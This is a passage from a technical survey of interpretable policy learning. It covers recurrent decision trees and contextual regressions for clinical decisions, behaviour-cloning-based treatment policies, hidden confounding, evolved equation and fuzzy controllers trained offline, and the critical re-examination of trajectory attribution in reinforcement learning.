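On the ADNI data, the finished trees had an average depth of 3.3 and about 40% fewer parameters than fixed-shape trees of the same depth.

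Pace and colleagues give the tree a memory by adding two outputs to each leaf's action probabilities. One predicts the patient's next readings, and the other is a short list of numbers that summarizes the patient's history. At the next visit, the tree takes this summary as input along with the new readings. In the standard version, each leaf always produces the same summary, and the tree passes on the one from the most probable leaf. The summary therefore records only which leaf the patient reached last time, so a tree with eight leaves has only eight possible summaries. That was enough for ADNI, but the simulated clinic was hard to learn this way, and Pace and colleagues had to use leaves that also transform the previous summary.

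At any given visit the patient's history is already fixed, so it only shifts the tree's thresholds. A doctor might see "temperature above 38.2" for a patient who seemed infected yesterday and "temperature above 38.8" for one who did not. But each question in the trained tree combines all the readings, so Pace and colleagues make it readable by keeping only the reading with the largest weight. This simplification lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 74.7% on ADNI, and from 79.9% to 75.9% on a task of predicting antibiotic prescriptions in intensive care. Adjusting the thresholds with the predicted readings recovered a little of the loss. The readable tree is therefore a simplified copy of the model that produced the main reported scores, and it needs its own measure of fidelity.

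Those headline scores were an AUROC of 0.62 for scans and 0.68 for antibiotics. A recurrent network scored 0.59 and 0.67, and a soft tree without memory scored 0.53 and 0.50. The antibiotics task used eight readings, such as temperature and white blood cell count, from 4,222 patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. Five British clinicians also rated how well they could understand each model's decisions. The tree without memory got 9.3 out of 10, POETREE 8.3 and INTERPOLE 7.3. The recurrent network, shown with a chart of which inputs mattered, got 0.3.

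The learned tree stops ordering scans once dementia is clear, which agrees with published guidelines. Pace and colleagues also used the tree to look for doctors' mistakes. At 8.4% of all visits, the doctor did not order a scan although the tree gave one a 90% probability, and they suggest that this may reveal flaws in care. But if the tree's probabilities are accurate, doctors would depart from a 90% prediction at most one time in ten. For such departures to make up 8.4% of all visits, the tree would have to make predictions that confident at 84% of visits or more, which is unlikely given its modest accuracy. Some of the apparent mistakes are probably cases where the tree was overconfident.

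### Memory as a change of weights

In POETREE, history moves the thresholds but does not change how much each reading counts. Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Policy Recovery*, let it change both. At every step, their method (CPR) uses a logistic regression, a weighted sum of the readings turned into a probability:

$$P(a_t = 1 \mid \text{history}, x_t) = \sigma(\theta_t \cdot x_t), \qquad \theta_t = g(x_1, a_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

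A recurrent network $g$ takes the history as input and outputs the weights $\theta_t$, including a constant term. The weight on temperature might be 1.2 for a patient not yet on antibiotics, so that a fever makes a prescription much more likely, and 0.2 for a patient already on them. A doctor can see from the weights how today's readings affect the decision, but not how the network computed the weights. In a second version, a network still sets the weights, but past readings and actions also enter the sum directly, so a reader can see how much each one adds.

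CPR predicted almost as well as black-box networks. Its AUROC was 0.72 for scans, the same as a recurrent network's, and 0.82 for antibiotics, where the best network scored 0.84. Plain logistic regression scored 0.66 for scans and 0.57 for antibiotics. For scans, Deuschel and colleagues also fitted a separate logistic regression to each distinct combination of context and visit, and these regressions together reached 0.71. CPR's network therefore added little for scans to what is in effect a lookup table of regressions.

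For antibiotics, CPR's weights fell into two main groups after the first day, according to whether the patient had received antibiotics the day before. Among patients already on them, high creatinine made the doctor less likely to continue. High creatinine can be a sign of kidney damage, a possible side effect of antibiotics, so the pattern makes medical sense. In one subgroup whose treatment changed for this reason, the pattern rested on just seven observations in the training data. Deuschel and colleagues made these medical interpretations themselves and report no survey of clinicians, so it is unclear whether doctors would learn anything from the weights.

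### The methods on equal terms

Published scores for the three methods are hard to compare. Deuschel and colleagues copied the figures for POETREE and INTERPOLE from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods, and their antibiotics data had one fewer reading. When Pace and colleagues ran INTERPOLE on ADNI, it scored 0.44, worse than guessing, although Hüyük and colleagues had reported 0.60.

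Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024), in *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?*, trained POETREE's recurrent tree and several other models on the same data for four tasks. Besides the ADNI scans, these were choosing drugs for rheumatoid arthritis and treating two conditions in intensive care, sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) and flare-ups of chronic lung disease. They included CPR only for the scans, because it handles only yes-or-no decisions. They also tried ordinary decision trees with a few simple facts about the patient's past. These are some of the AUROC scores:

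| Model | Scans | Arthritis | Sepsis | Lung disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, current readings only | 0.539 | 0.588 | 0.782 | 0.747 |
| Tree, previous treatment only | 0.538 | 0.947 | 0.906 | 0.950 |
| Tree, both of these plus running totals | 0.650 | 0.965 | 0.923 | 0.967 |
| POETREE's recurrent tree | 0.628 | 0.900 | 0.770 | 0.819 |
| CPR | 0.687 | – | – | – |
| Recurrent network | 0.680 | 0.968 | 0.957 | 0.965 |

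An ordinary tree with running totals of past readings and treatments did better than the recurrent tree on all four tasks. It is also easier to read, because it uses facts a doctor understands, such as "has taken this drug before", instead of a learned summary. The recurrent trees may have been at a disadvantage, because Matsson and colleagues tried only five random settings per model, and Pace and colleagues describe their trees as hard to train reliably. Even so, the ordinary tree is probably the better one to try first in a similar project.

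The second row of the table may be misleading. Doctors often continue a treatment, so "do the same as last time" predicts arthritis drugs very well, but it doesn't explain why a doctor changes them. A driving model that keeps braking because the car braked a moment ago has the same problem. In sepsis, the previous treatment predicted early decisions poorly, and its accuracy fell furthest below that of a model with the full history when a patient's condition was changing fast. An explainer should therefore report accuracy separately for the decisions where treatment changed. For arthritis, a tree needed around 30 leaves to get close to its best accuracy on those decisions, which is a lot to read.

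### From common practice to a recommended policy

A readable model of what doctors do can also be the basis for a policy. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) suggest recommending the treatments doctors most often give to similar patients. They fit a decision tree to the recorded treatments, keep the $k$ most frequent treatments in each leaf, and rescale their probabilities to add up to one. If doctors gave the patients in a leaf drug A 50% of the time, B 30%, C 15% and D 5%, then $k=1$ always recommends A, and $k=2$ recommends A with probability 62.5% and B with probability 37.5%. Setting $k$ to the total number of treatments gives the original behaviour policy.

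The choice of $k$ determines how many old records can be used to estimate how well the new policy would work (off-policy evaluation). With $k=1$, a patient whose doctor even once chose something other than the most common treatment contributes nothing to the estimate. If doctors choose the most common treatment 80% of the time, a five-visit record has a $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ chance of counting. With $k=2$, if the two most common treatments cover 95% of decisions, the chance is 77%.

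Matsson and colleagues also offer a more ambitious version, which recommends whichever of the $k$ most common treatments in a leaf has the best average outcome. For arthritis, they use one tree to predict whether a doctor will switch treatment and another to predict the new treatment, because a single tree would repeat the same splits for each previous drug. A third tree predicts the first treatment. Together, the three trees raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.949, but the same design made no real difference for sepsis.

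The study used 1,565 patients with arthritis and 11,482 with sepsis. For arthritis, the reward is 10 minus a score of disease activity at the next visit, and 10 on that score is the line between low and moderate activity. For sepsis, it is 100 if the patient survives and −100 otherwise. The table gives each policy's estimated value, averaged over 50 random splits of the data, and the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted patients who would give an equally precise estimate:

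| Policy | Arthritis: value | Effective sample | Sepsis: value | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' recorded practice | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment ($k=1$) | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| Two most common ($k=2$) | 0.0 | 566 | 74.6 | 278 |
| Three most common ($k=3$) | −0.5 | 639 | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best outcome among three | 3.2 | 17 | 85.3 | 6.9 |
| Deep Q-learning | 0.0 | 5.3 | 89.3 | 1.7 |
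| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1.3 | 97.9 | 1.6 |

For arthritis, always choosing the most common treatment would lower disease activity by an estimated 1.8 points per visit compared with recorded practice. The middle half of the estimates for this policy, 0.4 to 0.8, is well above the corresponding range for recorded practice, −1.2 to −1.0. But the 50 splits reuse the same patients, so these ranges understate the uncertainty. For sepsis, the estimated gain of 2.5 points corresponds to survival rising from 85.8% to about 87%, and the ranges overlap.

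Random treatment gets the highest score for sepsis, 97.9, which would mean that choosing doses at random saves 99% of patients. This estimate is worthless because it rests on the equivalent of fewer than two patients, and the high scores of deep Q-learning and the outcome-guided policy are only slightly more reliable. The policies based on common treatments score lower, but their scores are much easier to trust, at least as far as sample size goes.

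### When the reason is not in the record

A large effective sample does not help if doctors acted on something the record leaves out. *Medical world models* (2026) lists physician behaviour, institutional practice and the selection of patients for treatment as sources of such confounding in clinical data. This confounding could explain the arthritis gain. If doctors mostly depart from the usual drug when they notice an unrecorded complication, patients on the usual drug will do better for reasons unrelated to the drug.

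An invented ward shows what hidden confounding does to an explanation. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have mottled skin, a sign of poor circulation that the doctor can see but nobody records. The doctor gives antibiotics to exactly these 200 and pays no attention to heart rate. The record does include heart rate, which is fast in 160 of the patients with mottled skin and in 80 of the other 800:

| Recorded heart rate | Antibiotics | No antibiotics |
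|---|---|---|
| Fast | 160 | 80 |
| Normal | 40 | 720 |

A tree fitted to this record returns "antibiotics if the heart rate is fast". It matches 880 of the 1,000 decisions, so it predicts decisions on this ward quite well. On a second ward, where half of the patients without mottled skin have a fast heart rate, perhaps because they are anxious or in pain, it would match only 56% of the same doctor's decisions. If a nurse gave a patient with mottled skin a drug that slows the heart, the rule would predict no antibiotics, but the doctor would still see the mottled skin and prescribe them.

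The consequences are worse if someone uses the tree to choose treatments. Suppose antibiotics reduce the death rate of patients with mottled skin from 40% to 30%, and the other patients die 5% of the time with or without them. Among patients with a fast heart rate, 48 of the 160 treated patients die (30%), and 4 of the 80 untreated ones (5%). Based on these rates, the outcome-guided policy would recommend no antibiotics. An evaluation based on the record would predict 12 deaths among the 240 patients, but 68 would die, 16 more than under the doctor's current practice. The usual check for overlap would not detect the problem, because a third of the patients in this leaf went untreated.

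Matsson and colleagues assume that the record contains every factor that affects both treatment and outcome, and they warn that if it doesn't, the estimated value of the outcome-guided policy may be too high. They also argue that a readable model makes this assumption easier to examine. In the example, a doctor shown the rule might object that nobody prescribes antibiotics for a fast heart rate alone, and mention the patient's skin. But doctors will notice a false rule this way only if it looks odd, and many would probably accept this one because a fast heart rate can accompany infection.

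Poor accuracy can suggest that something is missing. No model in the 2024 comparison exceeded an AUROC of 0.69 on the ADNI scans. Matsson and colleagues point out that the models had every variable used in a published diagnostic policy, and they suspect that differences between institutions and doctors explain the low accuracy instead. ADNI is also a research study, and if its protocol set the dates of some scans, a learned rule could reflect the timetable rather than medical judgement. Good accuracy does not rule out a missing reason, since even a rule with perfect fidelity can identify the wrong cause, as the robot's sign rule did.

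### Describing a decision and giving its cause

"Two thirds of patients with a fast heart rate received antibiotics" is a description that anyone can check against records not used to build the tree. "The doctor prescribed antibiotics because the heart rate was fast" implies that the doctor would have decided differently if the heart rate had been normal and everything else had been the same. No recorded case shows this, because each patient had only one heart rate at the time of the decision. The tree supports the second statement only if we assume that the record includes everything the doctor reacted to. Knowing the doctor's reasons would still not show whether the antibiotics helped the patient.

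Even an accurate description may not fit any individual doctor. Suppose one doctor prescribes antibiotics above 38 °C and another above 39 °C, and they see equal numbers of patients. A tree fitted to their joint record will predict a 50% chance of antibiotics for a patient at 38.5 °C, which could be mistaken for hesitation even though each doctor follows a fixed rule. If the record shows who made each decision, the tree can split on the doctor and recover both rules. Otherwise, a probability near one half may reflect disagreement between doctors, an unrecorded reason or real uncertainty, and the log does not contain enough information to distinguish them.

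Researchers can sometimes learn more about what caused a decision by asking the doctors, if they are still available, to choose treatments for written cases that differ in a single detail. The doctor in the example would prescribe the same treatment regardless of the heart rate given, but would change it if the case mentioned mottled skin. Such a study puts no patient at risk. However, doctors may decide differently on paper than at a bedside, and researchers can test only the details they think to include.

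## Optimising a readable controller from recorded data

The methods in the last two sections describe decisions that a network or a doctor has already made. If the hospital is willing to replace its robot's controller, an engineer can instead search for a readable rule that earns a high reward and use it to control the robot. This requires a log that includes rewards, and a way to evaluate rules that nobody has run.

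Some methods evaluate readable controllers by running them in the environment. *BASIL* (2025), for example, evolves symbolic rules through online interaction. An engineer who has only a log can fit a model of the environment to the recorded transitions and test the rules in that model.

### Evolving equations

Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, do this with a method called GPRL, whose policies are short equations. Genetic programming keeps a population of small programs and improves it by selection, recombination and mutation. GPRL works as follows:

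1. Fit a neural network for each state variable that predicts how the variable will change, given the current state and action. Fit another that predicts the reward.
2. Generate a population of random equations from state variables, constants and operations such as +, ×, "if" and ">".
3. Let each equation choose the actions in simulated runs on the fitted model, and score it by the reward it collects.
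4. Build the next generation. About half of it comes from equations that won small tournaments, mostly after swapping parts with another winner. The rest are simplified equations, good equations with slightly altered constants, and new random ones.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, typically 1,000 times, and report the best equation found at each level of complexity.

The score of a policy $\pi$ is its average discounted reward over a fixed set $S$ of starting states:

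$$\tilde F(\pi) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s_0 \in S}\;\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\,\tilde r(s_k, a_k, s_{k+1}), \qquad a_k = \pi(s_k), \quad s_{k+1} = s_k + \tilde g(s_k, a_k),$$

where $\tilde g$ and $\tilde r$ are the fitted models of change and reward.

Suppose two candidates for the robot's speed are "1 − 2 × wetness" and "0.5 − slope". Swapping their last terms gives "1 − slope" and "0.5 − 2 × wetness", and a mutation might then change the 2 to 2.1. Complexity is a weighted count of an equation's parts. Each variable, constant, addition, subtraction and multiplication counts as 1, each division as 2 and each "if" as 5, so "1 − 2 × wetness" has a complexity of 5. Experts can change these weights to suit what they find readable.

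A search like this would be impossible on a physical machine. For a pole-balancing task, GPRL tested 1,000 equations in each of 1,000 generations, running each equation from 1,000 starting states for 100 steps. The total is $10^{11}$ steps, or about 80 years of balancing at 0.025 seconds per step.

### Equations against networks

The first benchmark was the mountain car, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Even the one-symbol policy "push in the direction you are moving" reached the top. On the fitted model, equations with a complexity of 5 or more had a median penalty of 41.8, compared with 41.0 for a neural policy that would have a complexity of 1,581 on the same scale.

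On the cart-pole task, where a cart must move to keep a hinged pole upright, the neural policy again did slightly better on the model, but the median equation did better on the true benchmark at complexities of 11 and above. The same happened on the Industrial Benchmark, a noisy simulation with delayed effects that resembles turbine control. Hein and colleagues conclude that the network had begun to exploit inaccuracies in the model. The ten cart-pole runs also agreed closely on which variables to use and in what proportions. This suggests that the equations are not accidents of the search, but it is not evidence that the model was right, because all ten runs relied on the same fitted model.

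They also evolved equations to imitate the neural policy, using the error in the predicted action as the score. These equations did about as well as GPRL's on the mountain car, worse at almost every complexity on the cart-pole, and very badly on the Industrial Benchmark. The imitation score treats all errors of the same size alike, whereas GPRL's score penalises only errors that reduce reward. However, the comparison did not test the strongest form of imitation, because the states came from the network's own simulated runs and the equations were evolved without VIPER-style weights or DAgger-style corrections.

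### Fuzzy rules

Engineers have long used *fuzzy controllers*, which blend the outputs of a few if-then rules according to how well each rule fits the current state. Suppose one rule outputs +1 ("fast") for a wetness around 0.1 and another outputs −1 ("slow") for around 0.7. If each rule's weight falls off as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, the weights at a wetness of 0.3 are 0.61 and 0.14. The weighted average of the two outputs is 0.64, so the robot drives fairly fast.

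Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2018), in *Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Controllers using Particle Swarm Optimization and Genetic Programming*, compared two ways of finding such rules from a log. FPSRL fixes the number of rules and their inputs, then tunes the numbers in the rules using a swarm of candidate settings that move towards the best found so far. FGPRL uses genetic programming to choose the inputs and the number of rules as well. On the task of swinging a pole up and balancing it, FPSRL did better on the model, but some of FGPRL's controllers did better on the true benchmark. Hein and colleagues suggest that the swarm had tuned its numbers to the model's mistakes. On the Industrial Benchmark, where the inputs include 30 past readings of six quantities, FGPRL found simpler rules that scored slightly better on the model.

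### One batch of data, eight methods

In their 2020 study, Hein and colleagues gave eight methods the same 10,000 cart-pole transitions. The table shows average penalties (lower is better), which are not on the same scale as the 2017 figures.

| Method | Readable | Penalty on the model | Penalty on the true benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPRL (equations) | yes | 1.88 | 2.71 |
| FPSRL (tuned fuzzy rules) | yes | 1.82 | 2.69 |
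| FGPRL (evolved fuzzy rules) | yes | 1.81 | 2.80 |
| Linear-quadratic regulator | yes | 2.23 | 3.01 |
| PID controller | yes | 2.03 | 3.04 |
| Neural policy tuned by a swarm | no | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| Neural Q-learning, best policy chosen with the model | no | 2.71 | 5.4 |
| Planning on the model at every step | no | 1.25 | 4.20 |

The linear-quadratic regulator is a classical design that assumes linear physics. A PID controller reacts to the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Here the readable controllers cost nothing in performance, though their advantage over the neural policy is small. One of GPRL's equations was

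$$\pi(s) = 6.98\,\theta + 2\,\dot\theta + \rho + 0.94\,\dot\rho,$$

where $\theta$ is the pole's angle, $\rho$ is the cart's position, and a dot marks a speed. Its penalty was 2.00 on the model and 2.73 on the benchmark. The cart mainly drives towards the side on which the pole is falling. The plus sign before $\rho$ looks wrong, because it pushes an off-centre cart further out. But doing so tips the pole back towards the centre, and the cart then follows it. A control engineer can check this kind of reasoning on paper, and the classical regulator weights the angle and its speed in nearly the same ratio.

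Hein and colleagues also built a physical cart-pole from cheap, noisy sensors. A person played with it using a game pad, which produced about 17,000 transitions, and GPRL's first equation from this log balanced the pole. They give no success rate, so this is a demonstration rather than a measurement. The equation contains the term

$$-\frac{\theta_{t-9}}{0.65 + \dot\theta_{t-8}},$$

which grows without limit as the pole's earlier speed approaches −0.65. A reader can spot this danger in seconds and add a safeguard. In a neural network, a similar flaw could go unnoticed until the pole reached that speed.

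### A chemical reactor

In *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor*, Hein and Labisch (2021) applied GPRL to a simulated reactor that makes polymers. A PID controller heats and cools the tank to reach a set temperature. For safety, they kept this controller and let the evolved equation adjust only the set temperature.

Ordinary production records would not have been enough, because they contain a constant set temperature. Hein and Labisch therefore recorded 100 new batches and changed the setting once in each, within the permitted range of 352 to 365 K. From the resulting list of equations, they and the process experts chose one with a complexity of 9, since longer ones scored hardly any better. Converted to kelvins and rearranged, it is

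$$\hat T = S + (S - T_{\text{now}}) - (T_{\text{now}} - T_{30\,\text{s ago}}) - 6.47,$$

where $S$ is the temperature the operator wants and $\hat T$ is the one the PID controller receives. The rule asks for more heat when the tank is too cold and less when it is already warming up. The last term aims below the target even when the tank is exactly on it, perhaps because the reaction gives off heat.

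The equation reduced the deviation from the target by 33.5% at a target of 358 K, 37.7% at 362 K and 30.1% at 365 K. At 352 K the reduction was only 0.3%, because the set temperature was already at its lower limit. All these tests used the simulation. A real plant would also need safety logic and a way to switch to manual control.

### Choosing among the log's own policies

A log often contains data from several policies, for instance because engineers tried different settings over the years. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Offline Reinforcement Learning by Inferring a Discrete-State Discrete-Action MDP*, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2024) proposed learning only which of these old policies to use in each situation. One neural network sorts the recorded actions by the policy that probably produced them, and another divides the states into a few regions. Together they define a small decision process,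 in which a state is a region and an action is "follow policy 3 here". The method estimates the transition probabilities by counting the log's moves between regions, and takes the rewards from the recorded ones. Value iteration, a standard algorithm, then finds the best policy for each region. A genetic algorithm keeps redrawing the regions to raise the estimated value.

In one test, a point on a square table had to reach the centre without falling off. The log came from four policies, each of which always moved the point in one diagonal direction. The method recovered all four, divided the table into four regions, and earned an average return of 91.3 out of a possible 100. TD3+BC, a common offline algorithm that stays close to the recorded actions, earned 20. In a second test, on a simulated gas turbine, the method recommended correcting accumulated errors more strongly at start-up than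 in steady running. This makes engineering sense, but Steckelmacher and Nowé could not test the recommendation because the simulation does not allow the settings to change during a run.

The resulting map is easy to read on a flat table, but nobody could draw it with ten state variables, and the regions would be as hard to interpret as the network that defines them. The genetic algorithm also selects for regions with high estimated values, so its boundaries may group transitions that turned out well by chance.

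### Searching for the model's mistakes

Any search that scores candidates on a learned model favours those whose performance the model overestimates, just as the maximum in Q-learning favours actions whose values are overestimated. The effect is strongest where the log contains little data.

Suppose 900 candidate rules keep the robot in situations that the log covers well. Each is truly worth 10 points per delivery, and the model's estimates of that value have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Another 100 rules take the robot into situations that the log barely covers. Each is truly worth only 7 points, but the errors have a standard deviation of 3. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best score will be about 11.6 in the first group and about 14.5 in the second, so the search will almost always pick a rule from the worse group. If the second group had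 1,000 rules instead of 100, its best score would rise to about 16.7, but the chosen rule would still be worth 7.

In the cart-pole table, planning on the model at every step gave by far the lowest penalty on the model, 1.25, but more than three times that on the true benchmark. The planner could choose any sequence of actions, so it could exploit every small model error it found. A four-term equation is much more constrained, which is probably why Hein and Labisch consider such controllers more robust. But a short equation does not protect against a broad error. If the model wrongly predicts that fast crossings of wet floors are safe, the search will return the minimal policy "always fast".

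Random exploration in the log reduces the problem. *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler, 2020) says that most earlier offline methods, including some of Hein's, implicitly assume the data contain enough of it. The 2017 cart-pole data met this assumption because they came from random actions, but the logs of a working plant usually contain too little random exploration.

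### Keeping the search honest

One remedy is to fit several models and distrust their predictions where they differ. According to Swazinna and colleagues, MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward, and MOReL ends a simulated run once the models' predictions differ too much. This fails if the models were all trained on data from the same dry floors and all predict that fast crossings are safe on wet floors too.

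Swazinna and colleagues instead penalise actions that the behaviour policy was unlikely to take. This penalty works even when the models agree. Their policies are neural networks, but an engineer could add the same penalty when scoring a policy written as an equation.

Shorter simulated runs also help, as they do when distilling a policy on a learned model. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a swing-up task, and attributes this to its short horizon and to replanning at every step. Replanning alone is not enough, since the cart-pole planner with the penalty of 4.20 also replanned at every step but looked 100 steps ahead.

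This caution can make a controller too conservative. In *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that excessive pessimism sacrifices generalisation, and propose keeping a distribution of plausible models so that the policy can explore cautiously beyond the data. *RENEW* (2026) tries to correct the model. People compare pairs of trajectories, and training makes the preferred one more probable under the model. An engineer who knows that wet floors are slippery could correct the robot's model this way without having to record real slips.

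The problem disappears if the environment's true rules are available. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model coding agent a fixed dataset and the environment's source code, and had it write the policy as a program. The agent's programs beat the offline learning methods tested on mazes and simulated kitchen tasks, but did worse than the best of those methods on walking robots and dexterous hands. On a set of instruction-following tasks, the agent succeeded every time without any recorded data, so its knowledge of those tasks must have come from the source code. Real settings such as a hospital floor have no source code to give the agent.

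### What the new equation leaves unexplained

An engineer can read every term of an evolved controller, and the controller runs exactly those terms. But it is a new policy, so it doesn't explain what the old one did. If the hospital's old network drove too fast past a ward, the equation that replaced it won't help an inspector find out why.

The equation also doesn't show why the search selected it. "Slow above a wetness of 0.3" may have scored best because the log contains many slips, because the model predicted slips without evidence from the log, or because a penalty lowered the scores of unrecorded fast crossings. The model used for scoring is usually a neural network, which is as hard to read as the policy the engineer wanted to avoid. The engineer can at least simulate a fast crossing on it and see what it predicts.

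## Tracing a decision to the training episodes behind it

If the hospital still has the log from which its old network learned, an inspector can attempt attribution and ask which recorded experiences, had they been absent, would have changed the robot's choice. (One can ask the same about an estimate of how well a policy performs.)

The most direct test is to delete an experience, retrain the policy from scratch, and compare the two policies. If a robot retrained without delivery 2, which included a slip, no longer slows down on damp floors, the original robot's decision to slow down there depended on that delivery.

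But testing one delivery at a time can miss causes. If the robot slipped on a damp floor during two deliveries, either one may be enough to make it cautious. Deleting only one then changes nothing, so the test misses both. The inspector therefore has to delete groups as well, and even 60 deliveries form more than $10^{18}$ groups.

### Deleting one cluster at a time

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, look for the smallest set of trajectories whose absence changes a decision. To make the search affordable, they delete only whole clusters of similar trajectories. Their method is for policies that learned offline, and it has five steps:

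1. Encode each trajectory. A neural network trained on sequences reads the observations, actions and rewards and outputs a vector for each. The average of these vectors is the trajectory's embedding.
2. Group the embeddings with X-means, a clustering algorithm that also picks the number of clusters.
3. Compute one embedding for the full dataset, and one for each reduced dataset that lacks a single cluster.
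4. Train a new policy on each reduced dataset, with the same algorithm, starting weights and settings as the original.
5. Ask every new policy for its action in the state in question. Keep the clusters whose removal changed the action most, and among these choose the one whose reduced dataset is closest to the full one.

For step 3, the method adds up the trajectory embeddings $t_i$, divides by a constant $M$, and turns the result into positive numbers that sum to one:

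$$s = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i t_i, \qquad \bar d_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\lambda}}{\sum_{k'} e^{s_{k'}/\lambda}},$$

where $\lambda$ is another constant. The distance between two datasets is the Wasserstein distance between their embeddings, which measures how much weight has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other.

Suppose the robot's deliveries form three clusters: dry corridors, slips on damp floors, and wet floors with signs. The original robot goes slow on a damp floor. It still does so after retraining without the dry corridors, but removing either of the other two clusters and retraining makes it go fast. Those two removals change the action equally, so the method attributes the decision to the slips if removing them changes the dataset less.

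Deshmukh and colleagues tried the method on three tasks:

| Task | Trajectories | Cut into pieces of | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-world (reach a goal, avoid lava) | 60 | not cut | 10 |
| Seaquest (an Atari submarine game) | 717 | 30 steps | 8 |
| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | 1,000 | 25 steps | 10 |

Each cluster requires one retraining, so the three tasks required 28 retrainings in addition to training the three original policies. The retrained policies can then be reused to explain any number of decisions.

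In the grid-world, the method attributes the agent's move right from cell (1, 1) to several trajectories, some of which never pass through that cell. In HalfCheetah, it attributes a set of joint torques, which means little to a layperson, to recorded runs in which the cheetah gets up from the floor.

In a study, ten people who knew the grid-world well saw a decision and several trajectories, and picked the trajectory that best explained the decision. They chose one from the attributed cluster 70% of the time. Two of the four trajectories in the published example were attributed, so guessing would succeed half the time. When participants could pick every relevant trajectory, nine chose one of the attributed pair, but participants chose the other about as often as a random trajectory. Deshmukh and colleagues take agreement as a sign that the method matches human understanding, and disagreement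 as a sign that people overlook the real causes and need such a tool. This means no result could have counted against the method. The participants' answers, like the clinicians' preferences for INTERPOLE, show only that the output looks plausible.

### How much is retraining noise?

The published Seaquest results allow a stricter test. The table below lists the clusters by how much removing each one changed the dataset, from least to most. The value is the expected return from the start of the game, estimated from the trained policy rather than measured by playing.

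| Cluster removed | Estimated value | Actions changed | Distance from full dataset | Decisions attributed to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 87.3 | 93% | 0.20 | 31% |
| 7 | 89.2 | 92% | 0.31 | 26% |
| 0 | 50.9 | 92% | 0.48 | 11% |
| 4 | 58.2 | 90% | 0.55 | 10% |
| 6 | 70.9 | 92% | 0.70 | 10% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 94% | 0.90 | 3% |
| 1 | 57.6 | 90% | 0.95 | 5% |
| 2 | 66.7 | 92% | 1.00 | 4% |

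The new policy disagreed with the original about 90% of the time, regardless of which cluster was removed. Action change therefore hardly separates the clusters, and the attributions follow dataset distance almost exactly. Removing cluster 3 sharply lowered the policy's estimated value, yet the method attributes the fewest decisions to that cluster. It attributes more than half of the decisions to clusters 5 and 7, although removing either one raised the estimated value above that of the full dataset. According to the paper's text, the original policy matches or exceeds all the others, but the tables contradict this for Seaquest and for HalfCheetah, where policies trained on three of the reduced datasets scored higher.

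If the distance between two joystick actions depends only on whether they match, the rule in step 5 should choose cluster 5 whenever removing it changes the action, which happens 93% of the time. But the reported share is 31%, so the calculation must have used either a finer distance between actions or different states. The paper says only that it assumes a metric.

Much of the 90% change in actions is probably noise from training, rather than evidence that every cluster is vital. Seaquest has 18 joystick actions, so two policies that chose at random would differ 94% of the time. Neural networks trained twice on the same data can settle on different actions when several are about equally good. Deshmukh and colleagues kept the starting weights fixed, but deleting any data changes the batches that the network learns from, so the two training runs soon diverge.

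Even moderate noise makes the results misleading. If retraining flips the robot's choice on a damp floor 30% of the time regardless of which cluster is left out, the probability that at least one of eight retrained policies flips is $1 - 0.7^8 = 94\%$. The method would therefore nearly always identify a responsible cluster, even when none exists.

The inspector can measure the noise by retraining ten times on the full log and ten times without each cluster, using a different random seed each time. If the choice flips in three of the ten full-log runs and in nine of the ten runs without the slips, chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. Testing eight clusters this way takes 90 trainings instead of nine, and the inspector should demand stronger evidence because there are eight comparisons. Deleting random sets of the same size would also separate the effect of losing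 those particular trajectories from the effect of having less data. Deshmukh and colleagues report neither repeated retraining nor random deletions.

They do report a second set of Seaquest policies, trained with a different algorithm, and note that the attributions were similar. This is weaker support than it seems. The dataset distances are the same by construction, because both sets use the same data and clusters. The figures for changed actions also match the first set's to four decimal places in all eight rows. Two separately trained sets of policies would not produce that, so one column is probably a copying error.

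The grid-world results are more convincing. The policy trained on all the data had the highest estimated value, removing a cluster changed only 2% to 14% of actions, and three of the ten clusters received all the attributions. The agent there learns a table of values rather than a neural network, so training noise is less likely to affect the results.

### The 2024 reproduction

In the reproducibility study of 2024, Abdel Sadek, Nulli, Velja and Vincenti tested four claims from the original paper and added two more Atari games, Breakout and Q*Bert. They had the original code only for the grid-world and wrote the rest themselves. These are their verdicts:

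| Claim | Grid-world | Seaquest | HalfCheetah | Breakout | Q*Bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing trajectories lowers the estimated value | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Clusters correspond to meaningful behaviours | yes | no | no | unclear | unclear |
| Distant trajectories influence decisions | yes | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| People recognise the attributed trajectories | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear |

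On the first claim, seven of the ten reduced datasets in HalfCheetah gave a higher estimate than the full one, as did two of five in Q*Bert. The "yes" for Seaquest deserves less weight than it appears to, because the two studies compared very different policies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained each policy there for ten rounds of 100 steps, whereas the original paper trained until performance stopped improving. Their full-data policy had an estimated value of 3.6, compared with 86.0 in the original. They also used a newer version of the game.

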